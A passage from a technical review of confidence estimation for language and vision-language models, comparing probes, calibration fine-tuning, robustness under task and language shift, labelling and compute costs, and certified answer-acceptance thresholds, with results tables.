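The ranking term in this loss pushes the probe to rely on features of the hidden state that change when a black image replaces the real one, without labels for whether an answer is grounded. If the two images produce nearly the same state, the probe has to give them nearly the same score, and training has taught it to give lower scores to states like those from a black image. After training, the probe needs only the real image. It computes the score before the model writes its answer, so, like P(IK), the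 score can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question about the same image.

The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photos from the GQA dataset and tested them on about 30,500 questions from seven datasets. Six of the seven were not used in training, including sets of medical images and financial charts. The two baselines that came closest were P(I Know), the same kind of probe trained with log loss alone, and InternalInspector, a larger network that reads several kinds of internal state from every layer.

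| Answering model | ECE: P(I Know) | ECE: InternalInspector | ECE: BICR | AUROC: P(I Know) | AUROC: InternalInspector | AUROC: BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.085 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.089 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.057 | 0.773 | 0.719 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.079 | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.764 |
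| Gemma-3-27B | 0.089 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.766 | 0.749 | 0.786 |

BICR has the highest AUROC on all five models, but its lead is small on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, where InternalInspector has a clearly lower ECE. A fitted correction could change how the methods rank on ECE.

The estimated gain from the black images depends on the comparison. Removing the ranking term from BICR lowered its average AUROC from 0.786 to 0.753. But P(I Know), which has no ranking term and was tuned with the same hyperparameter search as BICR, reached 0.766, so a reasonable estimate of the gain from the whole loss is about 0.02. The other trained baselines kept their published settings, so comparisons with them are less fair.

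The pattern of gains partly fits the explanation. The gains were smallest on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in an image. A model can answer many of these from knowing which objects usually appear together. On questions where the model behaved the same way with and without the image, BICR's Brier score was significantly better than the baseline's in 31 of 35 comparisons.

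The methods that only prompt the model did much worse. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.557 and an ECE of 0.380. Rescaling could repair the ECE, but an AUROC this close to 0.5 means the scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Retraining the model to separate seeing from reasoning

Altered images can also provide the signal for retraining a model. CSP, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds noise to the part of an image that a question is about and trains the model to state lower confidence when there is more noise. The noise level is an easy label to produce, but it doesn't show whether an answer is correct. Training on it can teach a model to lower its confidence as an object becomes harder to see, but doesn't determine how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy.

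Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from RLCR, the reinforcement learning method that subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. They argue that a single confidence score mixes up two kinds of error, since a model can misread a diagram or reason badly from a correct reading. Their model therefore writes:

1. a description of the image, followed by its visual confidence $c_v$;
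2. its reasoning, followed by its reasoning confidence $c_r$;
3. the answer.

The overall confidence is the harmonic mean

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v+c_r},$$

which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3, it is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

A program can grade the answer, but nobody has graded the descriptions. Xiao and colleagues therefore construct a substitute. They cover 80% of the image with random patches and measure how much the model's token probabilities for its own description change, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. They also measure the average entropy $H$ of those probabilities with the original image. A description counts as certain if it depends on the image and the model had little doubt about the words:

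$$S=\ln D-\ln H.$$

When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 image descriptions, this measure separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the other measures tested.

Training standardizes $S$ within each batch and converts it to a target $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=\lambda_1 z-\lambda_2(\Phi-z)^2-\lambda_3(c_v-\tilde S)^2.$$

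When an attempt scores worse than the others, a further adjustment changes the penalty on each token of the description by up to 10%. It raises the penalty for tokens with low visual certainty and lowers it for those with high visual certainty.

The standardization makes the visual target relative to the batch, so a description of average certainty gets a target of 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are correct. With a visual confidence of 0.5, the overall confidence can't exceed 0.67, however sound the reasoning. The visual term therefore lowers confidence on many answers, and the visual confidence shouldn't be read as the probability that the model saw the image correctly.

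The researchers trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them in mathematics and science:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best retrained baseline | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
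| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best retrained baseline | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Only part of the smaller model's drop in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 is new, because the best baseline, whose figures match those for RLCR, had already reached 0.167. Higher accuracy also explains part of the drop. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.94. At that confidence, raising accuracy to 72.7% would by itself cut the ECE to about 0.21. None of the baselines was a fitted correction, which could have lowered the ECE further. The rise in AUROC from 0.694 to 0.763 is better evidence of progress, because rescaling a single score can't produce it.

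When the researchers changed only RLCR's output format, splitting the confidence in two, the ECE was 0.164 and the AUROC 0.682, about the same as before. Adding the visual target brought them to 0.121 and 0.751, and the token adjustment accounted for the rest of the improvement. The improvement also varied by test. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, the smaller model's ECE was 0.335, almost the same as the baseline's 0.340.

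A second experiment removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual math problems, so that the model couldn't know the answers:

| Qwen3-VL-4B, average confidence | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

After VL-Calibration, the model's confidence depends much more on having an image. However, a missing image is easy to notice, and it is harder to tell when the model has misread an image or relied on learned patterns instead of the image.

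VL-Calibration and BICR have not been compared directly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test VL-Calibration, and the two teams used different questions, so the AUROCs for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.801 with BICR's probe and 0.764 after VL-Calibration) don't show which method is better. VL-Calibration made the model more accurate, which the probe can't do.

### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

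If a model's stated confidence is an assessment of its reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the confidence. A later experiment tested this by swapping parts of the reasoning. The confidence barely changed, and it changed slightly less after training than before.

This is evidence against the natural reading of "reasoning confidence", that the model checks its steps and reports how sound they are. The scores can still be useful, because a model can learn which questions and images usually lead to mistakes, and a score based on that can be well calibrated and rank answers fairly well. Li and colleagues' experiment with text supports this interpretation, since most of the signal in their model's stated confidence came from the question alone. The result also fits the test with missing images, since removing an image changes the question itself, not the steps that follow.

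It remains unclear what the confidence does depend on. The model may set it when it reads the question and the image, or it may use parts of the reasoning that the swaps left in place. A small change in confidence could be correct if the swapped steps had little effect on the answer. But a score that doesn't depend on the reasoning can't flag an error in a particular solution, which is what a user would most want it to do.

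A related problem is that RLCR and VL-Calibration train answers and confidence with one reward, so an update meant to improve the confidence can also change the answers. DualRead removes this conflict by training the two separately. Fan and colleagues' test of a separate confidence output for text suggests that separate training has little downside on math but a larger one on code.

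## Do the scores hold up when the task, format or wording changes?

Every fitted confidence score depends on the questions used to fit it. Temperature scaling matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on those questions. A probe may have learned which of their topics are hard, and a fine-tuned model may have learned to state the numbers that were common in its training data. On new questions, any of these methods can give unreliable scores.

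### When accuracy falls from 80% to 50%

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a raw score of either 0.993 or 0.64. On 400 graded questions it gets 80% right, and the best temperature is 2, which takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.993 means odds of 144 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or 0.92. A score of 0.64 means odds of 16 to 9, which become 4 to 3, or 0.57. A developer then uses the same temperature on 400 harder questions, of which the model gets only half right:

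| Raw score | Corrected score | Right on the original questions | Right on the harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 0.92 | 240 of 260 (92%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| 0.64 | 0.57 | 80 of 140 (57%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The AUROC is 0.75 on both the original and the harder questions, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.25 because accuracy falls by 30 percentage points and the average confidence score by only 5. If the system answers whenever the score is at least 0.9, and an error loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains, it gains 60 points on the original questions and loses 300 on the harder ones.

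A new temperature can't repair this, because no temperature can move 0.64 below 0.5. Bayes' rule can, provided that right answers still get the higher score as often as before, and so do wrong answers. If accuracy changes from $a$ to $a'$, a calibrated score $p$ should then become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

Here the last factor is 1/4, so odds of 12 to 1 become 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75), and odds of 4 to 3 become 1 to 3 (0.25). This correction requires only an estimate of the new accuracy, and grading 100 answers gives one to within about 10 percentage points. On real data the condition rarely holds exactly, and the ranking can also get worse.

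### Probes on new tasks and languages

The ranking is where probes are most vulnerable. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on data that was progressively less like the test data. They discarded answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, 1 is the best possible order, 0 is a random one, and a negative value is worse than random. The table compares SAPLMA, reading a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the probability of the generated text, which requires no fitting:

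| Data used to train the probe | Short answers: probe | Short answers: text probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
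| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beats text probability only when its training data comes from the test dataset. Text probability is useless on long answers, and the probe is little better when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

The choice of layer matters much more on new data than on familiar data. A probe on the last layer scored 0.54 on short answers from its own dataset, not far below the middle layer's 0.63. When the probes were trained on different tasks, the last layer scored −0.14 and the middle layer 0.35. A researcher who validates only on familiar data could pick a layer that fails on new data. New probes trained on the unfamiliar datasets worked there, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness, but in a form the old probes couldn't detect.

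*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in math, but not consistently to other domains. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that probes need to be trained jointly on several datasets to transfer.

Code allows a cleaner test because the same problem can be solved in several programming languages. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict whether a program was correct in one language and tested them in another, on different problems. The probes' average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss-20b. The probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct had a nearly constant AUROC, about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.69 for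 gpt-oss-20b. The change of language therefore removed the probes' whole advantage over this probability on gpt-oss-20b and most of it on Qwen3-Coder-30B.

When Campos and colleagues tested methods on programs in a new language, the AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but 0.58 to 0.64 when they compared only programs written for the same problem. Most of what carried over was the ability to recognize hard problems, which helps a developer decide where to run tests but not which of two solutions to keep.

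*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's answers to French questions and tested it on five other languages. On MKQA, a set of translated search queries, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian and 0.64 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87, so the model's hidden states did contain the information needed to rank the Japanese answers. Length-normalized likelihood ranked those answers much better than the French probe, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.56 against the French probe's 0.16.

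Across all pairs of languages, ranking transferred best between related languages, while calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. The calibration result is what one would expect from the worked example, but accuracy alone doesn't explain how well calibration transfers. On questions from Global-MMLU, a translated knowledge test, the French probe's ECE was 0.16 in French and 0.42 in Russian, although the model's accuracy differed by only 5 percentage points.

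### Fine-tuned models in new domains

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state a number with each answer. They built the targets as follows:

1. The model answers each training question ten times, and the researchers record the share of answers that match the most common one.
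2. They replace this share with the model's actual accuracy on questions with the same share. Eight matching answers out of ten might become 0.35.
3. They add a little random noise and train the model to give its most common answer together with the resulting number.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The researchers also tested the models on medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In the columns marked "both", the models had also learned to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly.

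| Model and test | ECE: before | ECE: number | ECE: both | AUROC: before | AUROC: number | AUROC: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
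| GPT-4.1-mini, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, medicine | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
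| Llama-3.1-70B, law | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, misconceptions | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The gains in the training domains look larger than they would on ordinary questions. To balance the training and test sets, Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 84% of all TriviaQA questions but only 56% of those in the test set, and this lower accuracy makes an overconfident model look worse before training. The team didn't remove such questions from the medical, legal and misconception tests.

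The thinning may also explain why ECE rose on TruthfulQA for both models. They learned to assign confidence on questions they often got wrong, but they answered about 80% of TruthfulQA correctly. If they carried over the low confidence, they would have been underconfident on TruthfulQA, the reverse of the worked example.

Another experiment, which left out step 2, supports this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE after training was 0.25 to 0.40 in the training domains, instead of 0.04 to 0.08, while AUROC hardly changed. So the ranking came from agreement among samples, and the calibration came from a correction fitted to graded answers. Fine-tuning stored that correction in the weights, but the correction still reflects accuracy on the training questions. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was much less well calibrated outside its training task.

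Training on a single domain transferred less well. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on TriviaQA alone, its ECE on GSM8K was 0.38, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%.

The choice between two questions tests whether the training improved a general sense of confidence. If it had, a model trained to state numbers should also have become better at choosing the question it was surer of. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more:

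| Training | Medicine | Law | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Numbers only | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Choices only | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Training on numbers alone or choices alone didn't improve the other skill. After training on choices, average ECE on numbers was unchanged across the three tests, and AUROC fell by 0.02. Training on both improved both skills in GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse on choices after training on both (0.66) than after training on choices alone (0.69).

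Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate skills. Changing the question format seems to cause less trouble than changing how the model reports confidence, since Kapoor and colleagues' adapter carried over from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when the way of reporting confidence stayed the same.

### Rewording the prompt

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained a small separate text classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Their Calib-1 method reads one model's answer, and Calib-n reads the answers of several models to the same question, so disagreement among them can lower the score. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions with four prompt styles. The table gives the ECE for Gemma-2-27B on Natural Questions:

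| Method | Asks for a confidence | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.395 | 0.235 |
| Sequence probability with Platt scaling | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.226 | 0.133 |
| Calib-n | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.088 |

No method was best in every setting. Across models, datasets and prompts, the ECE of sequence probability and stated confidence rose as accuracy fell, while the trained classifiers' ECE stayed fairly level.

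The Platt scaling in this comparison was weak. Its Brier scores for Gemma-2-27B ranged from 0.264 to 0.293, but giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.25 or lower. A better fit would have narrowed the gap to Calib-n. No classifier in the main results was trained with one prompt style and tested with another, so the results show that the method works in many settings, but not that a trained classifier transfers between them.

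A second study led by Xia measured the effect of wording directly. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five estimators on nine models, using three measures that need no grades:

- how much the score of an answer varies when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't;
- how much the score varies among answers that mean the same thing;
- how much further apart the scores are for answers with different meanings than for equivalent ones.

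The first two should be low and the third high. A constant score would do perfectly on the first two and get zero on the third. The table restates their averages as amounts of variation:

| Estimator | Variation across prompts | Variation among equivalent answers | Extra gap between different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.194 |
| The same with Platt scaling | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
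| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.229 |
| Calib-1 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.091 |

Platt scaling and Calib-1 scores change the least when the prompt changes. All five estimators give fairly similar scores to equivalent answers, though likelihood is the least consistent. Only P(True) and likelihood are better than random numbers at separating answers with different meanings.

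However, these measures depend on how widely the scores are spread. Platt scaling divides all three figures for likelihood by four or five, mostly because it squeezes the scores into a narrower range. Dividing the third column by the first roughly corrects for this. By that ratio, the trained classifier, Calib-1, does best at 5.5, followed by P(True) at 3.8, likelihood at 2.8 with Platt scaling and 2.3 without it, and stated confidence at 0.7.

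The test was harder for stated confidence than for the other scores, because the researchers reworded the request for confidence itself, for example by asking for a phrase instead of a number. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the wording. When the researchers reworded only the request for an answer, the average variation in stated confidence fell to 0.032.

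Xia and colleagues left out agreement among samples. This method gives equivalent answers the same score by construction if they are grouped correctly, but a new prompt could still change how often each answer appears.

### How far training-free scores escape the problem

A training-free estimator can't be fitted to the wrong questions because it has no training data. Its ranking can also be steady across languages. On MKQA, likelihood had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.81 in Spanish, Russian and Japanese.

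A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not work on another. In the worked example, a developer could skip the temperature and accept every answer with a raw score of 0.993. On the original questions, 92% of the accepted answers would be right, but on the harder ones only 75% would be. Choosing a threshold this way is a form of fitting, and it fails for the same reason. In practice, for example, Ma and colleagues' token averages for Llama-3.1-8B were well calibrated on GSM8K but not on GSMHard.

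The ranking can fail too. In Kyriakou and colleagues' Spanish test on MKQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Its ECE of 0.19 looked fairly good only because the model was right 18% of the time and the scores were apparently all close to zero.

Stacey and colleagues combined the two kinds of score. Their method relies on the probe for questions that resemble the probe's training data and shifts toward text probability as the hidden states get further from that data. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on all other data, using the same scale as before. On long answers from unfamiliar data, it did no better than chance because text probability was uninformative there.

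## What does each route cost in labels and computation?

A fitted confidence score can stop working when the questions or the answering model change, so a developer may have to fit it again. The table compares the labels and computation needed for the four levels of intervention. A pass is one run of the network over a text, and a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day.

| Level | Graded answers | One-time computation | Extra computation per question | Access | Work after a change of answering model |
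|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | None | None | Almost none for token likelihood, about one pass for P(True), several more answers for sample agreement | Text or token probabilities | None, except choosing a new threshold |
| Fitted correction | Tens to about 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none beyond the raw score | The raw score | Grade new answers and refit |
| Fitted probe | About 1,000 to hundreds of thousands | Generating the answers, then a short training run | Usually no more than one pass | Hidden states | Grade new answers and train a new probe |
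| Changed weights | About 1,000 to 20,000, or more with reinforcement learning | Minutes to several GPU-days | A few tokens for a stated number, about one pass for a separate adapter | Weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | Grade new answers, repeat the training and recheck accuracy |

### Labels

The price of a graded answer depends mostly on whether a reference answer already exists. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade about 150,000 answers to medical image questions against reference answers, at a cost of about $41, or roughly 0.03 cents per answer. On a sample of 200 free-text answers, the model's grades matched a non-expert human's 96.5% of the time.

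Without reference answers, people have to grade the model's answers. If an expert needs one minute per answer, 1,000 answers take 17 hours and 20,000 take more than eight 40-hour weeks. The smaller number is often enough, since Kapoor and colleagues found 1,000 graded answers almost as useful as 20,000.

The answering model also has to generate the answers, which can take far longer than training on them. For *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) sampled 245,760 answers to math problems from Qwen3-8B to train a probe. Sampling took 14.2 hours on one B200 GPU, and training the probe took about 15 seconds.

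A developer who trains the model with reinforcement learning can avoid this step, because that training already produces graded answers. CoCal, a method from Ni and colleagues, trains the probe on those answers. Over five math tests, this probe's average ECE was 0.096 and its AUROC 0.896, compared with 0.120 and 0.872 for the probe trained on fresh samples. The reused answers included more mistakes because many came from early in training, and Ni and colleagues suggest that this reduced overconfidence.

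Other developers can draw fewer samples. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, probes trained on 10 sampled answers per question did about as well as probes trained on 100.

### When does a training run pay for itself?

Sample agreement has no training cost, but it uses extra computation on every question. A tuned estimator has the opposite pattern, so it becomes cheaper after enough questions. With all costs in GPU-seconds, the break-even number of questions is

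$$N=\frac{T+G}{ks-e},$$

where $T$ is the cost of the training run, $G$ the cost of generating the training answers, $k$ the number of extra samples that the estimator replaces, $s$ the cost of each sample, and $e$ the cost of the estimator's own pass.

Kapoor and colleagues report 1 to 3 GPU-days per run, or 86,400 to 259,200 GPU-seconds. If each sample takes one GPU-second, drawing ten extra samples per question uses as much computation as the run after about 8,600 to 26,000 questions. The table adds the other requirements one at a time, assuming 0.2 GPU-seconds for the estimator's pass and 20,000 training answers.

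| Assumptions | Break-even number of questions |
|---|---|
| Training run only, ten extra samples of 1 second | 8,600 to 26,000 |
| Adding the estimator's own pass | 8,800 to 26,400 |
| Adding the generation of the training answers | 10,900 to 28,500 |
| The same, with 60 seconds per answer | 2,100 to 2,400 |
| The same, with 60 seconds per answer and only one extra sample | 21,500 to 24,400 |

The estimator's own pass makes little difference. Longer reasoning lowers the break-even point because each question now saves nearly ten minutes of GPU time. Generating the training answers then uses the most GPU time, almost 14 GPU-days. With 1,000 training answers instead of 20,000, the break-even point would fall to about 240 to 530 questions.

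The rows with 60-second answers are for an adapter that reads only the question and the final answer. If it reads all the reasoning, training and running it also take more computation. If the computation for every step grows by the same factor, the break-even point doesn't change.

The last row is there because reasoning models may not need ten extra samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that could write up to 60,000 tokens per answer. Its score averages the share of samples that agree with the most common answer and the mean stated confidence of those samples. If two samples agree and state confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

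| Average AUROC | Math | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

The combined score did better with two samples than either signal did alone with eight. Del and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so a developer who needs probabilities would still have to fit a correction.

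The computation needed varies even more for training than for sampling. Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner in 4 minutes on four GPUs, using 2,000 graded answers. If generating each answer takes one GPU-second, the total is 2,960 GPU-seconds, and ConfTuner takes less computation than drawing ten extra samples per question after about 300 questions. One of their baselines, SaySelf, draws 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions. At the same rate, those nine million responses would take 104 GPU-days. CALM, the method that raises the entropy of a model's answers, falls in between. Jin and colleagues trained it in a few hours on one GPU, and it adds no delay when the model answers.

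These sums leave out hyperparameter search, which multiplies the computation needed for training. They also don't compare the quality of the scores. Token likelihood needs almost no extra computation, so a tuned estimator can never use less and is worth training only if its scores are better. Training-free estimators that need much more computation can also be hard to beat on quality. In Ni and colleagues' math tests, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.904, slightly above CoCal's 0.896, although its ECE was higher, at 0.129.

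### Starting again with a new model

When a developer replaces the answering model, the old grades no longer apply, because they describe the previous model's answers. The questions and reference answers remain usable. If a program or another model can do the grading, new labels take little effort, but if experts graded each answer by hand, most of that work has to be done again.

A probe trained on one model may not run on another. Ni and colleagues' probe takes 8,192 numbers from Qwen3-8B but would need 10,240 from Qwen3-14B. Smaller changes to the model do less harm. When they applied probes to Qwen3-8B at other stages of the same training run, the AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and the ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. Results were less consistent on versions trained for many steps with RLCR.

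A separate estimator that reads answers as text, like one of Kapoor and colleagues' adapters, can run on any model's answers, so the developer can test it on a new model before deciding whether to retrain the estimator. If the calibration-tuning changed the answering model itself, the developer has to repeat the whole run on the new model.

### Certifying a threshold

Even a training-free score needs labels if a system accepts answers without review, because the labels are used to choose the acceptance threshold. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of the accepted answers in a graded set, such as 20%, are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this with many models, scores and sets of labels, and the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. Picking the threshold that looks best on a small sample favors thresholds that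 did well on that sample by chance.

Certified selective prediction allows for this luck. For a single model, their procedure is:

1. Fix the model, the confidence score, the highest acceptable error rate (here 20%) and the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails (here 5%).
2. Grade the model's answers to a set of calibration questions.
3. Take 100 candidate thresholds, spread evenly over the ranked confidence scores.
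4. For each threshold that accepts at least 30 answers, count the errors and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most 20%. If there is none, accept nothing.

If $k$ of the $m$ accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate $p$ at which

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(m,p)\le k\bigr)=\frac{0.05}{100\,e}\approx 0.00018.$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(m,p)$ is the number of errors among $m$ answers that are each wrong with probability $p$. Dividing by 100 accounts for choosing among 100 thresholds, and the constant $e\approx 2.718$ comes from the type of bound the researchers used. If the true error rate were above the bound, so few errors would be extremely unlikely.

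Suppose the limit on the error rate is 20%, and a threshold accepts 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the upper bound is about 25%, so the threshold fails. With 20 errors among 200 answers, the bound is 19.6% and the threshold passes. With no errors, 39 accepted answers are enough for a 20% limit, but a 10% limit requires 82 and a 5% limit requires 168.

In the same tests, certified thresholds led to more than 20% error on new questions in only 1 of 210 cases, where the error was 20.3%. The guarantee applies only to new questions of the same kind, and only while the system is unchanged. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which certifies answers to math problems, describes its guarantee as covering the complete frozen pipeline, including the step that generates candidate answers, so replacing the answering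 model voids the certificate.

Weaker guarantees let a system accept more answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses a method that guarantees its target error rate only in the limit as the calibration set grows, not at any finite size. With a target of 15%, it accepted 46.2% of answers on a conversational test and 58.7% on a medical one, 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more than a standard bound allowed. The average error rates were 14.3% and 13.8%, both below the target.

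### What do the labels buy?

*Adapt or Calibrate?* tests nine confidence estimators on five vision-language models and three medical benchmarks. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, PATH-VQA has 6,111 about pathology images, and GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties. Four of the estimators are probes, which the researchers first trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photos, without medical data.

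The table shows results on SLAKE, where about 1,000 labels were used only to certify a threshold. Each threshold applies to all five models at once. The times are for Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes 248 milliseconds to generate an answer.

| Estimator | Added time per answer | AUROC | ECE | Answers accepted at a certified 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Under 1 ms | 0.659 | – | 11.5% |
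| Token entropy | Under 1 ms | 0.658 | – | 11.5% |
| P(True) | 199 ms | 0.646 | 0.240 | 9.9% |
| Stated confidence | 473 ms | 0.632 | 0.301 | 0% |
| Average over ten paraphrases and the original question | 2,639 ms | 0.634 | 0.150 | 3.6% |
| SAPLMA | Under 1 ms | 0.628 | 0.129 | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 176 ms | 0.681 | 0.031 | 7.6% |
| CCPS, which disturbs the hidden states slightly | 902 ms | 0.543 | 0.177 | 0% |
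| BICR | 176 ms | 0.695 | 0.203 | 6.0% |

BICR, the probe trained with blacked-out images, has the best AUROC, but plain token likelihood certifies almost twice as many answers. AUROC depends on the order of all the answers, while a certificate depends on the number of errors among the most confident ones. InternalInspector has by far the lowest ECE, but it also certifies fewer answers than token likelihood.

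SAPLMA's time advantage over the other probes comes partly from how the researchers measured it. They assumed that the system had saved the hidden states SAPLMA uses while answering, but their times for BICR and InternalInspector include another pass to recompute the hidden states.

The acceptance rates are low partly because all five models share one threshold, even though their accuracy differs widely. With a separate threshold for each model, the best estimator certified 48% to 55% of the SLAKE answers from each of the three most accurate models.

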